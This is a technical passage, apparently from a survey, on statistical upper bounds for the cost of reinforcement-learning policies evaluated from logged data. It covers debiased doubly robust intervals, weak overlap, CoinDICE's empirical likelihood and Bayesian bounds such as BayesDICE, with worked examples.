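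The analyst must now estimate both ω and Q, and a normal interval needs each error to shrink faster than N^(−1/4). Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* that this is unrealistic for complicated problems. If the true cost function has about two derivatives, a typical neural-network estimate converges too slowly once the state contains four or more variables. They expect ω to be even harder to learn.

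They correct Q̂ before using it. They estimate a conditional ratio τ, which measures how often the target policy visits each state-action pair after starting from a particular state and action, relative to how often that pair appears in the log. With τ̂ in place of ω̂, the formula above corrects the fitted cost at that starting point, and the corrected function then replaces Q̂ in the main estimate. After one such correction, the bias is roughly the product of three errors instead of two, so each only needs to shrink faster than N^(−1/6). A second correction lowers the requirement to N^(−1/8). For 6,000 transitions, these thresholds are 0.11 for the standard estimator, 0.23 after one correction and 0.34 after two. With enough corrections, any polynomial rate is enough.

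The method relaxes only the accuracy assumption. Shi and colleagues still assume that both ratios are bounded, so the log must cover the target policy's behaviour from every starting point considered. They acknowledge that τ may be much harder to learn than ω, and did not check how well their networks estimated τ. Each extra correction increases the variance in finite samples and makes the computation considerably slower.

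In a toy problem with three states on a circle, Shi and colleagues added random errors of a chosen size to the true Q and ω. Over 200 repetitions, the standard interval reached its nominal 90% coverage only when the errors shrank like N^(−1/2). Shi and colleagues' interval also reached it when the errors shrank more slowly, like N^(−1/4) and N^(−1/6).

They then used two simulators with continuous states: CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and one that imitated data from patients with diabetes. Each log had 20 or more trajectories, with 300 steps per trajectory for CartPole and 200 for diabetes, and they again repeated each experiment 200 times. They report that their 90% and 95% intervals achieved nominal coverage in all cases and were only slightly wider than the standard doubly robust intervals, which covered the true value less often than they should. The paper shows the coverage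 rates only in plots. With 200 repetitions, a method whose true coverage is 95% typically shows a rate between 92% and 98%, so "nominal" here allows for a few percentage points either way.

These results support the claim that errors in the fitted functions can make ordinary doubly robust intervals too narrow or off-centre. They are weaker evidence about upper bounds on rare costs, because the intervals are two-sided and Shi and colleagues varied the amount of data and the difference between the policies but not the rarity of the outcome.

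### Weak overlap and heavy-tailed weights

Even a bounded ratio is often too much to assume. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue where customers arrive faster under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. Long queues become much more common, and the ratio grows without limit as the queue gets longer. They cap the estimated ratio at a level that rises as data accumulate. If the square of the true ratio has a finite average over the log's distribution, the resulting cost estimate is approximately normal in large samples, under conditions similar to those above. Otherwise the estimate still converges, but more slowly, and they do not prove that it becomes normal, so the multiplier 1.645 has no justification in that case.

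Mehrabi and Wager also show that this condition can be demanding. When the largest single-step weight is 2, as for the vehicle, their guarantee of normality requires the influence of the current state to shrink by more than half at every step. If it shrinks by only 10% per step, in some problems any estimator would need about 190 times as much data to halve its error, instead of the usual four times. This is a worst case, and many systems are easier.

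Capping also biases the estimate in a direction that depends on the fitted function Q̂. The cap weakens the correction in states that are far more common under the target policy than in the log. The estimate therefore stays too low if Q̂ understates the cost in those states, and too high if Q̂ overstates it, which is the safer error for an upper bound.

More recent work deals with a single decision, such as whether to treat a patient. Some patients may have almost no chance of receiving a treatment, so the few who do receive it get very large weights. Analysts often drop patients whose probability of treatment is below 10%, but the interval then describes a different group of people. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, keeps everyone and raises very small probabilities to a threshold, which falls as the sample grows. The threshold has to be high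 enough to keep the weights small, so that the average is roughly normal, but low enough to limit the bias from changing the weights. The fitted outcome function removes part of that bias.

Dorn proves that if the fitted functions are accurate enough, some thresholds satisfy both needs and the usual normal interval is valid in large samples, even when the weights have infinite variance. But the required accuracy increases as overlap weakens, from errors that shrink like n^(−1/4) to errors that shrink like n^(−1/3) in the worst case. With 10,000 observations, these rates are 0.1 and 0.046. If the fitted functions meet only the usual requirement, the coverage rate can fall to zero as the sample grows.

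In Dorn's simulations with very weak overlap, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 observations and 95.3% with 100,000. These rates are encouraging, but the samples are large. The theory also assumes that no outcome is perfectly predictable, which would be false if a treatment never harmed a certain group of patients, so rare costs are again difficult to handle.

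Dorn also reanalysed data on right heart catheterisation, where the 10% rule discards 18% of the patients. With the rule, the estimated increase in mortality is 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. Keeping all patients gives an estimate of 6.1 with a standard error of 1.8, which raises the one-sided 95% upper bound from 8.6 to 9.1. The difference between the two estimates implies a harm of 7.4 points among the discarded patients, although that difference could be due to chance.

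*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) bounds the treatment effect instead of estimating it as a single number. When overlap is so weak that no regular estimator of the effect converges at the usual 1/√n rate, the bounds still converge at that rate and have asymptotically valid confidence intervals. When overlap is somewhat better, an interval around the ordinary estimate is narrower in large samples than one based on the bounds, though the bounds can give the narrower interval in borderline cases.

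An upper bound on cost could likewise use the corrected estimate where the log supports the target policy's actions and assume the maximum cost elsewhere. If 4% of patients lack support and the harm is at most 1, the assumption adds at most 0.04. Over many steps, the share of episodes that reach an unsupported state can grow quickly. The vehicle reaches such a state in every episode under the target policy, so its upper bound would be the maximum cost.

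## Empirical-likelihood bounds from distribution correction

A normal interval around a doubly robust estimate gets its upper bound by adding a fixed number of standard errors. Empirical likelihood instead reweights the logged observations and takes the highest average cost possible without the weights straying too far from equal. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a policy's cost by combining it with the distribution-correction ratio, though the paper is written in terms of rewards.

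### A cost value as a weighted average over the log

Let d_π(s,a) be the share of discounted time that the target policy spends on a state-action pair, and let d_D(s,a) be that pair's share of the data distribution. The distribution-correction ratio is

ω(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / d_D(s,a).

Weighting each logged cost by this ratio turns an average over the log into an average over the target policy's behaviour:

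(1 − γ) J_C(π) = E_D[ ω(s,a) c ].

The behaviour policy does not appear in the formula, and the analyst does not need it to find ω either. The time that the target policy spends on a pair has to equal the time it spends there at the start plus the time that flows in from other pairs:

d_π(s′,a′) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) π(a′|s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a) T(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′),

where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and T gives the transition probabilities. The log provides information about T, and the analyst knows π.

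Suppose a machine can run fast or slow and the target policy always runs it fast. It starts cool. After a fast step, a cool machine is hot with probability 0.1, and a hot machine stays hot with probability 0.5. Running fast while hot costs 1, and γ is 0.9. The share h of discounted time that the machine spends hot satisfies

h = 0.9 × ( 0.1(1 − h) + 0.5h ),

so h is 0.14. If hot, fast steps make up 5% of the log, their ratio is 0.14/0.05 = 2.8. The weighted average cost is 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.14 per step, and the cost value is 0.14/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4. The analyst can estimate both transition probabilities from the fast steps in the log, whatever rule the behaviour policy used to choose between fast and slow.

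### Empirical likelihood for a plain mean

For a plain average of n independent costs Z₁, …, Z_n, the upper bound is the largest value of Σ p_i Z_i that an analyst can reach with weights p_i that are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

(1/n) Σ f(n p_i) ≤ ξ/n.

The left side is a divergence, which measures how far the weights are from the equal weights 1/n. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so equal weights have a divergence of 0. The weights that satisfy the condition form a divergence ball of radius ξ/n. Art Owen's classical method uses f(t) = −2 log t + 2t − 2. The condition then becomes −2 Σ log(n p_i) ≤ ξ, which limits a likelihood ratio.

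In the earlier log of 100 one-step episodes from the target policy, five had a cost of 1. For a one-sided 95% bound, ξ is 2.71, the square of 1.645. The highest average cost allowed comes from raising the weight of each costly episode from 1% to 1.88% and lowering that of each harmless one to 0.95%. The bound is 5 × 0.0188 = 0.094, which is closer to the exact bound of 0.102 than the normal approximation of 0.086 is.

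The method gets closer because it follows the skew of the data. Its upper bound is 0.044 above the average of 0.05, while the matching lower bound is only 0.028 below it. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists this asymmetry as a typical feature of empirical likelihood. As a drawback, it notes that the two ends of an interval need separate calculations, but an upper bound on cost needs only one of them.

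Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show that many other choices of f also give the right coverage rate in large samples. If the data are independent with a finite variance, the bound is approximately

average + √( ξ s²/n ),

where s² is the sample variance. With ξ = 2.71 this is the usual normal bound, so any advantage over the normal approximation can only appear in limited samples. The analyst never has to estimate the variance separately, because the reweighting accounts for it.

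### Choosing the radius

The correct radius ξ depends on whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, and confusing the two changes the confidence level without any visible sign in the result. The usual theorem sets ξ to the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, 3.84 (1.96²). That gives a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end in the example is 0.104 instead of 0.094. Duchi and colleagues prove that a one-sided 95% bound needs the 90% quantile, 2.71. The published CoinDICE algorithm for an upper bound uses the two-sided quantile, so a user who asks for 95% gets a nominal 97.5%.

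The margin also depends on the scale of the divergence. The approximation above requires f″(1) = 2, but plain Kullback–Leibler divergence, with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, has f″(1) = 1. The same reweighting then has about half the divergence, so the ball of radius ξ/n allows larger reweightings and the margin grows by a factor of about √2. The table shows the effect on the log with five costs, with ξ = 2.71 throughout.

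| Divergence | f(t) | f″(1) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 2 | 0.086 |
| Doubled Kullback–Leibler | 2t log t − 2t + 2 | 2 | 0.090 |
| Classical empirical likelihood | −2 log t + 2t − 2 | 2 | 0.094 |
| Plain Kullback–Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | 0.108 |

In large samples, the extra factor of √2 turns a nominal 95% upper bound into a 99% one, since 1.645 × √2 = 2.33. Dai and colleagues correct this in their algorithm by halving the radius. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) likewise gives a logarithmic divergence half the radius of (t − 1)². Halving the radius for a divergence that already has f″(1) = 2 is a dangerous mistake because it lowers the coverage of a nominal 95% bound to about 88%.

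Papers sometimes print these constants inconsistently. Duchi and colleagues report simulations with ½(t − 1)² and ξ = 3.84, which should make the interval cover the true value more than 99% of the time in large samples. The coverage they measure settles near 95%, so the factor of ½ is probably a misprint.

Those simulations also show that coverage can approach its nominal level slowly. The intervals were for the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve, with 1,250 repetitions at each sample size. On a problem of stocking 20 products, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 78% of the time with 100 observations and 93% with 1,000. On a problem about the average of the worst losses from a heavy-tailed distribution, coverage was 46% with 100 observations, 67% with 10,000 and 94% only with 100,000. Duchi and colleagues attribute the low coverage on the heavy-tailed problem to bounds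 that were still too low, which would be unsafe when bounding a cost. Part of this underestimation comes from choosing the decision on the same data, so a policy fixed in advance should be less affected.

### How CoinDICE builds the bound

CoinDICE applies this reweighting to the logged transitions, whose ratios ω are also unknown. The derivation has four steps.

1. **Write the cost value as a linear program.** Among all non-negative functions d(s,a) that satisfy the flow equation, find the one with the highest expected cost. For a fixed policy only d_π satisfies the equation, so the maximisation has nothing to choose yet.
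2. **Project the constraints onto features.** The flow equation imposes one constraint for every state-action pair, which is far too many in a large problem. The analyst picks p features φ(s,a) and only requires the two sides of the equation to agree on the average of each feature. With d = ω d_D, the constraints become

   E_D[ (1 − γ) φ(s₀,a₀) + ω(s,a) ( γφ(s′,a′) − φ(s,a) ) ] = 0,

   where s₀ is a starting state and the target policy picks a₀ and a′.
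3. **Reweight the transitions.** Replace the equal weights on the n logged transitions with weights p_i inside the divergence ball. The same weights apply to the costs and to the constraints, so each choice of weights describes a slightly different environment with its own ratios and its own cost value. The upper bound is the highest of these cost values.
4. **Add multipliers.** A vector β of Lagrange multipliers penalises violations of the constraints.

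The result is a saddle-point problem, in which some variables maximise an expression while others minimise it:

U = max_{ω ≥ 0} min_β max_p Σ_i p_i ℓ_i,

ℓ_i = (1 − γ) Q(s₀,a₀) + ω(s,a) ( c + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ), with Q = βᵀφ.

The upper bound on J_C(π) is U/(1 − γ). The multipliers define a function Q that serves as a fitted cost-to-go, and ℓ_i is the contribution of transition i to a doubly robust estimate with distribution-correction ratios, multiplied by 1 − γ. In large samples, U is therefore close to that scaled estimate plus √ξ standard errors. CoinDICE differs from the normal interval mainly in solving for ω and Q together and in its behaviour on small logs.

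With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best weights have a simple form for any given ω and Q:

p_i ∝ exp( ℓ_i / λ ).

A transition's weight grows exponentially with its contribution to the cost. The analyst chooses λ, which controls how fast the weight grows, so that the weights lie exactly on the edge of the ball. In the example with five costs, the doubled divergence gives λ = 1.6, so each costly episode counts e^(1/1.6) = 1.87 times as much as a harmless one.

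The bootstrap also reweights the log, since an episode drawn twice has double weight. It uses hundreds or thousands of random reweightings, each of which needs a new fit, and takes a quantile of the results. CoinDICE searches directly for the reweighting that gives the highest cost within a set distance of the original weights. It solves two optimisation problems, one for each end of the interval, but each is harder than an ordinary fit. With neural networks, the search can stop short of the optimum, and gradients become very noisy when λ approaches 0. To limit this, Dai and colleagues keep the weights within the set distance throughout and update them less often than the networks.

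Lee and colleagues explain that COptiDICE uses a related bound during training. Bayesian methods replace the ball with a posterior distribution over the ratios. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro had already built an empirical-likelihood bound for one-step problems with known importance weights, and *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) still includes it as a baseline.

### The error from using features

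Projecting the constraints loosens them, so more functions d satisfy them and the maximum can only rise. Dai and colleagues limit the rise. If some combination of the features is constant, then with unlimited data

0 ≤ (projected value) − (1 − γ)J_C(π) ≤ 2 min_β max_{s,a} | Q_π(s,a) − βᵀφ(s,a) |,

where Q_π is the true cost-to-go. The features only have to represent this one function, which is a weaker requirement than policy completeness, the condition for bootstrapping FQE.

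For an upper bound on cost, this error is safe because it raises the bound, but it can be large. If the best combination of features misses the cost-to-go by up to 0.1, the projected value can be 0.2 too high. With γ = 0.99, that can add as much as 20 to the cost value, most of a limit of 25. If the analyst converts costs to rewards and takes a lower bound, the same inequality makes the reward too high and the cost too low. The inequality also assumes that ω can be any non-negative function. Restricting ω to a small class can lower the maximum, so the error may no longer be safe even for an upper bound on cost.

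### What the coverage theorem requires

The main theorem states that, under several assumptions, the coverage rate of the two-sided interval approaches, as n grows, the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom is at most ξ.

- The logged transitions are independent draws from one distribution, and the analyst can sample starting states.
- The features represent the cost-to-go well enough that the projection error is zero.
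- The true ratio has a finite upper limit and belongs to the class of functions that the analyst searches.
- The saddle-point problem has a unique solution.
- The divergence is smooth and satisfies f″(1) = 2.

The policy must also be fixed beforehand. According to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nearly all methods for off-policy intervals make this assumption.

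Real logs consist of trajectories, so their observations are not independent. Dai and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to environments where the influence of the past fades quickly, and Duchi and colleagues analyze a closely related interval in that case. The reweighting accounts for the variance of single observations but not for the correlations between them. If the correlations make the true variance of the average four times as large, the margin is half as wide as it should be, and a nominal 95% upper bound covers the true cost only 79% of the time. Duchi and colleagues propose splitting the sequence into a few long sections, computing a bound on each, and using the spread of these bounds with a t-distribution. For CoinDICE, as for FQE with resampled transitions, the problem disappears in the limit if Q is correct and the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future.

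Uniqueness matters because an optimiser that can choose among several equally good solutions will pick the one that happens to look best in the sample. Duchi and colleagues give the exact limit for minimisation problems. With two equally good solutions whose errors are independent, a nominal 95% upper bound holds only if both errors are small enough, which happens about 0.95² = 90% of the time. With ten such solutions, the rate falls to about 60%. CoinDICE minimises over β but maximises over ω, so several optimal functions Q would lower the bound in this way, while several optimal ratios would raise it. The second case is harmless and is likely to be common. If the features represent the cost-to-go exactly but are fewer than the state-action pairs, every ratio that satisfies the projected constraints gives the same cost.

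### A guarantee for finite logs

Dai and colleagues also prove a result that does not rely on n growing without limit. For the chi-squared divergence, the interval contains the true value with probability at least

1 − 12 exp( c₁ + 2(d_ω + d_Q − 1) log n − ξ/18 ),

once the analyst widens it by an amount κ at each end. Here d_ω and d_Q measure the complexity of the function classes for the ratio and the cost-to-go, and c₁ depends on these and on an unspecified constant.

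The price is high. Take n = 10,000 and the simplest possible classes, with d_ω = d_Q = 1. Leaving out c₁, a 95% guarantee needs

ξ = 18 × ( log 240 + 2 log 10,000 ) = 430,

compared with 3.84 for the asymptotic interval, so the margin is more than ten times as wide. The correction κ is at least 11Mξ/(6n), where M is an upper limit on the size of ℓ_i. If a step costs at most 1 and the ratio can reach 100, M is at least 100 and κ is at least 7.9, although the average cost per step cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore empty at this sample size. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative and test only the asymptotic version.

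### What the experiments measured

The experiments compare CoinDICE with three intervals built on step-by-step weighted importance sampling: one from a concentration inequality, one from a t-test and one from the BCa bootstrap. Dai and colleagues drew 200 datasets for each setting, counted how often the interval contained the true value, and recorded its median width.

The simplest task has two actions and one step. The target policy picks the better action 95% of the time and the behaviour policy 55% of the time. CoinDICE's intervals were especially narrow, and their coverage was close to the nominal level. The t-test and the bootstrap also had coverage close to the nominal level, but did worse on small datasets.

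The differences were larger on FrozenLake and Taxi, two tasks with long trajectories and γ = 0.99. On both, CoinDICE had more accurate coverage and narrower intervals than the alternatives. FrozenLake is a slippery grid with 100 steps per trajectory. Its logged data came from the optimal policy with random actions added, which lowered the average reward from 0.74 to 0.24. Taxi has 2,000 states and 500 steps per trajectory.

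These comparisons are stronger evidence for distribution correction than for empirical likelihood. Every competing method multiplied importance weights along the trajectory, which works badly over hundreds of steps. The paper doesn't test a normal interval around a doubly robust estimate with the same ratios, or a bootstrap of FQE, so it can't show how much empirical likelihood contributed. It also reports coverage rates only in plots, and only for two-sided intervals on rewards. With 200 datasets per setting, those rates are again accurate only to within a few percentage points.

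The neural-network test, on a simulated robot arm (Reacher), used 25 trajectories of 100 steps. CoinDICE's coverage was worse here, but still more accurate than the importance-sampling methods' coverage. Dai and colleagues suspect that the optimiser did not find the exact solution. The "true value" was the median estimate from a large ensemble of networks trained on off-policy data. If all the networks had understated the reward by the same amount, an interval around the wrong number would still have counted as a success. The test therefore measures whether the interval covers chance variation, but not whether it covers model bias, which a cost bound also has to cover.

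### Costs that the log does not contain

Reweighting can only change how much weight the costs already in the log receive. If every logged cost is 0, as in the rare-cost example, every reweighted average is 0, so the bound is also 0 regardless of the radius.

In the earlier case where one episode in a hundred costs 100, a log with one costly episode gives a classical bound of 3.6, above the policy's expected cost of 1. But the bound is 0 on the 37% of logs without a costly episode, so it covers the expected cost no more often than the bootstrap does. Converting costs to returns between 0 and 1 protected importance-weighted bounds, but it doesn't help here because the constraints force the weighted ratios to average 1. A log without costs therefore has a weighted return of exactly 1 and an upper bound on cost of 0.

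Balls based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another, avoid this limitation because they include distributions with unobserved outcomes. Duchi and colleagues point out that the known finite-sample guarantees for these balls shrink only like n^(−1/d) for d-dimensional data, and that the optimisation is often harder. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

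Actions missing from the log cause a separate problem. Suppose an episode has one step, the target policy always takes action B, and the log contains only action A. The fitted cost Q(B) then appears in ℓ_i only through the starting term, and no logged transition constrains it. Since β minimises the expression, Q(B) drops to the lowest value the function class allows. If that value is 0, the upper bound assigns the unseen action no cost. Converting to returns does help here, because the same minimisation gives B the lowest possible return and hence the highest possible cost. But the conversion also reverses the safe direction of the feature error. Computing the bound both ways and keeping the larger one protects against either error alone.

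## Bayesian bounds and what a posterior probability promises

Reweighting a log without costs, as CoinDICE does, cannot produce a cost that nobody observed. A Bayesian analyst can allow for such costs by stating beforehand how probable each possible cost value is. This statement is the prior distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the log under each possible value, and rescaling the result gives the posterior distribution. A 95% credible upper bound is the 95% quantile of the posterior, the number U for which

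P( J_C(π) ≤ U | D ) = 0.95.

The probability attached to a confidence bound is how often the bound would hold if the log were collected repeatedly. A Bayesian bound treats the log as fixed, and its posterior probability describes what the analyst should believe about the policy's cost, given the prior and that log.

### When no cost has occurred

In the earlier rare-cost example, the target policy always takes action B, which has a true cost of 0.05, and the log contains ten harmless uses of B. A convenient prior for B's cost probability p is the Beta(1, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1). It is uniform for b = 1 and favours small probabilities for larger b. Ten harmless uses turn it into Beta(1, b + 10), so the 95% credible bound is

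1 − 0.05^(1/(b+10)).

| Prior | Expected cost before the data | 95% bound before the data | 95% bound after ten harmless uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.238 |
| b = 99 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| b = 289 | 0.0034 | 0.0103 | 0.00997 |

With the third prior, the policy passes the check against the limit of 0.01, although its true cost is five times that limit. The ten observations had almost no effect on this result, because the prior is already equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 288 harmless uses. Setting b = 0 in the same formula gives the exact Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.259, which corresponds to an extremely pessimistic prior that puts nearly all its weight on probabilities close to 1.

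Over repeated logs with ten uses of B, the uniform prior does fairly well. If B's true cost were 0.24, the bound from this prior would be too low in 6.4% of logs, slightly more than the permitted 5%. The prior with b = 99 does badly at the actual cost of 0.05. Its bound is high enough only if at least two of the ten uses are costly, so it covers the true cost in 9% of logs.

This failure is consistent with the posterior probability. If a company tests many policies whose costs follow the prior with b = 99, the bound holds for 95% of them on average. It fails mostly for the unusually dangerous ones, and only 0.6% of the policies have a cost above 0.05.

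A correct prior also limits the share of deployed policies that are bad. With confidence bounds, the company that tested 1,000 policies could deploy almost as many bad policies as good ones. With credible bounds, every policy that passes the deployment gate has at most a 5% posterior probability of exceeding the limit, so on average at most 5% of the deployed policies exceed it. This holds even if the company used the same log to choose the policy, since the posterior already takes the whole log into account. But the company needs good evidence for its prior, such as the accident rates of many comparable policies.

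### A posterior over transition models

In longer episodes, the cost value depends on many unknown transition probabilities. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the Dirichlet distribution, the usual prior for problems with finitely many states. This prior acts like a set of imaginary transitions from each state-action pair, to which the analyst adds the logged ones. Computing an upper bound then takes four steps.

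1. Add the logged transition counts to the prior's counts.
2. Draw a complete transition model from the resulting posterior.
3. Compute the target policy's cost value in that model by solving a system of linear equations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and take the 95% quantile of the cost values.

The procedure resembles the model-based bootstrap, but a sampled model can contain transitions that are absent from the log. The quantile has to be taken over the cost values of the sampled models, not over the costs of single simulated episodes. After the ten harmless uses, the prior with b = 99 gives the next use a 0.9% chance of being costly, so the 95% quantile of simulated episode costs would be 0, even though the cost value is positive in every sampled model.

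A prior that looks neutral can be very optimistic. Suppose a state-action pair can lead to any of 1,000 states, one of which is an accident. A flat Dirichlet prior adds one imaginary transition to each state, so the prior mean probability of an accident is 1 in 1,000. After ten logged transitions without an accident, the 95% credible bound on the accident probability is 0.003. If the analyst had used only two states, "accident" and "no accident", the bound under a flat prior would have been 0.238. The certificate depends on how finely the analyst divides the harmless outcomes.

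*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) recommends hierarchical priors when the log is much smaller than the number of states. These priors share information between states, but sampling from the resulting posteriors usually requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower simulation method.

For a fixed policy, the computation is manageable. With 1,000 sampled models, the posterior probability that the cost is at or below the reported quantile is typically within 1.4 percentage points of 95%. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues avoid sampling by deriving approximate formulas for the posterior mean and variance from the transition counts. The formulas leave out higher-order terms, which matter most when the counts are small.

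Searching for the best policy is much harder. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study the percentile criterion, which for costs becomes

minimise u over π and u, subject to P( J_C(π) ≤ u | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The solution is the policy with the lowest credible upper bound. According to the survey, finding it is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the parameters, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Uncertainty about rewards alone is manageable if the prior is Gaussian. For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet prior, Delage and Mannor optimise a second-order approximation of the expected return. The resulting policy is within order 1/√(δN*) of the best one, where N* is the number of logged transitions from the rarest state-action pair. If any pair is missing from the log, N* is 0 and the error bound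 is infinite, even if a good policy would never visit that pair.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an ensemble of learned models as an approximate posterior and finds that the median of their predicted returns closely tracks the true return. The median may be a good estimate, but it is not useful as an upper bound on cost, because under the posterior the true cost has a 50% chance of exceeding the median predicted cost.

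### How BayesDICE works

*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2022) puts a distribution on the correction ratios rather than on the transition model. Its method, BayesDICE, needs neither a learned model nor the behaviour policy. Stated in terms of costs, the method has five steps.

1. **Choose a prior p(ω) over ratios.** The paper uses a normal distribution with variance 1.
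2. **Measure how badly a ratio violates the flow equation.** As in CoinDICE, features φ stand in for the many separate constraints. The violation is

   ℓ(ω, D) = ‖ average of [ (1 − γ)φ(s₀,a₀) + ω(s,a)( γφ(s′,a′) − φ(s,a) ) ] ‖².

   With unlimited data, the true ratio would make it 0.
3. **Allow for a finite log.** Even the true ratio violates the equation slightly on a finite log, so the method tolerates violations up to ε. It looks for a distribution q(ω) that stays close to the prior but gives a high probability to ratios with ℓ(ω, D) ≤ ε.
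4. **Replace that probability with something easier to optimise.** By Markov's inequality, the probability is at least 1 − E_q[ℓ(ω, D)]/ε. The method therefore minimises

   KL(q ‖ p) + (λ/ε) E_q[ ℓ(ω, D) ],

   where the first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior and λ sets the weight of the constraint.
5. **Turn ratios into cost values.** Each draw of ω from q gives an average weighted cost (1/n) Σ ω(s,a)c. The 95% quantile of these averages, divided by 1 − γ, is the upper bound on J_C(π).

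### Whether the result is a posterior

If q could be any distribution, the minimum in step 4 would be

q(ω) ∝ p(ω) exp( −(λ/ε) ℓ(ω, D) ).

Bayes' rule has the same form, but uses the probability of the log given ω instead of the exponential. *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) uses the term "Gibbs posterior" for a distribution built this way from a general loss. Yang and colleagues call the likelihood implied by their loss improper, and their 2020 preprint states that no explicit likelihood is available. BayesDICE therefore produces a regularised approximation rather than a true Bayesian posterior. It also restricts q to normal distributions, with means and variances from a neural network, which adds a second approximation.

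The user's choice of λ/ε affects the width of the interval. Take a single unknown ratio w with a nearly flat prior, and suppose that ℓ is about k(w − ŵ)² near its minimum ŵ. The spread of q is then √(ε/(2λk)). Quadrupling λ halves the spread without any new data, but quadrupling the length of the log leaves it unchanged unless the user also adjusts λ or ε. In an ordinary posterior, the spread shrinks automatically because the likelihood grows more informative with each observation.

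The paper's theorem establishes that the true ratio satisfies ℓ ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−nε²/(2C)), where C depends on the sizes of the features and ratios. This supports the constraint in step 3, but it does not establish how often the final interval contains the true value, so it does not determine the right width.

BayesDICE also has no prior on the costs, so its upper bound on a log without costs is 0, like CoinDICE's, regardless of the prior on ω.

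### What the BayesDICE experiments measured

Yang and colleagues drew 200 datasets for each setting and computed two-sided intervals at nominal levels from 60% to 95%. The tasks were a two-armed bandit with 50, 100 or 200 samples, FrozenLake with 50 or 100 trajectories, Taxi with 20 or 50, and Reacher with 25. They report that BayesDICE's intervals were narrow and that their coverage closely followed the nominal level on all four tasks. As with CoinDICE, the coverage rates appear only in plots, so they can be read only to within a few percentage points.

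The bootstrap, t-test and concentration bounds again used products of importance weights, but the FrozenLake and Taxi tests were also repeated with distribution-correction weights for these methods. BayesDICE and CoinDICE still did much better, so the long products of weights do not fully explain their advantage.

Varying the prior mean of the ratios from 0.1 to 10 and the prior variance from 0.1 to 1 barely changed the intervals. That is reassuring about the prior on ω, but the experiments did not vary how rare the costly outcomes were.

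The paper mainly aims to rank policies by reward. Its experiments on the bandit and Reacher compared five target policies over ten random seeds. The method draws policy values from the approximate posteriors, scores every possible ranking (120 for five policies) and picks the one with the best average score. This worked best when the score matched the user's goal, such as having the best policy among the top two. But on Reacher, ranking by the mean or a confidence bound did about as well on two of the measures, precision and regret. In the 2020 preprint, ranking by a lower bound on reward almost always did worse than ranking by the mean. That result is weak evidence against pessimism for cost limits, because a ranking score does not penalise a policy for exceeding a fixed limit.

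BayesDICE treats the posteriors of different policies as independent, although they come from the same log. If each of five policies has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, independence implies a 23% chance that at least one does, but the true chance could be 5% if their errors coincide. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) derives a joint posterior for several policies in one-step problems. An analyst can use it to compute, for instance, the probability that a new policy beats the current one by a chosen margin.

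### When a credible bound reaches its nominal coverage

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which credible and confidence bounds agree in large samples. Bochkina's version for independent observations assumes that the model has a fixed number of parameters, depends smoothly on them and includes the true distribution. The prior density must also be continuous near the true parameter values. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) specifies that the prior must not rule out any parameter values. Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the standard error of an efficient estimate. A 95% upper credible bound is then roughly the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and its coverage approaches 95%.

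The approach can be slow if the prior is wrong. When the true cost is 0.05, the credible bounds from two of the earlier priors have these coverage rates.

| Uses of B | Uniform prior | Prior with b = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 9% |
| 100 | 96% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 93% |

In a large transition model, the prior may matter for much longer. A table with 2,000 states has 1,999 free probabilities for each state-action pair, and many pairs may have only a few observations. *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (2018) studies regressions in which the number of coefficients grows with the sample, a case the classical theorem does not cover.

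PAC-Bayesian bounds use a prior but hold even if it is wrong, though they become looser when the data disagree with it. A 2016 survey found few experiments with them in reinforcement learning.

If the model is wrong, more data may not help. Bochkina explains that the posterior then concentrates on the parameters that bring the model closest to the data distribution, but its variance generally differs from the sampling variance of the estimate. In the earlier example of delivery robots with loose wheels, a model that treats the logged steps as independent gives a posterior about a third as wide as it should be. Resampling single transitions causes the same error. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that a wrong model can also make credible sets too wide. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes combining approximate posteriors with bootstrap resampling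 as a remedy.

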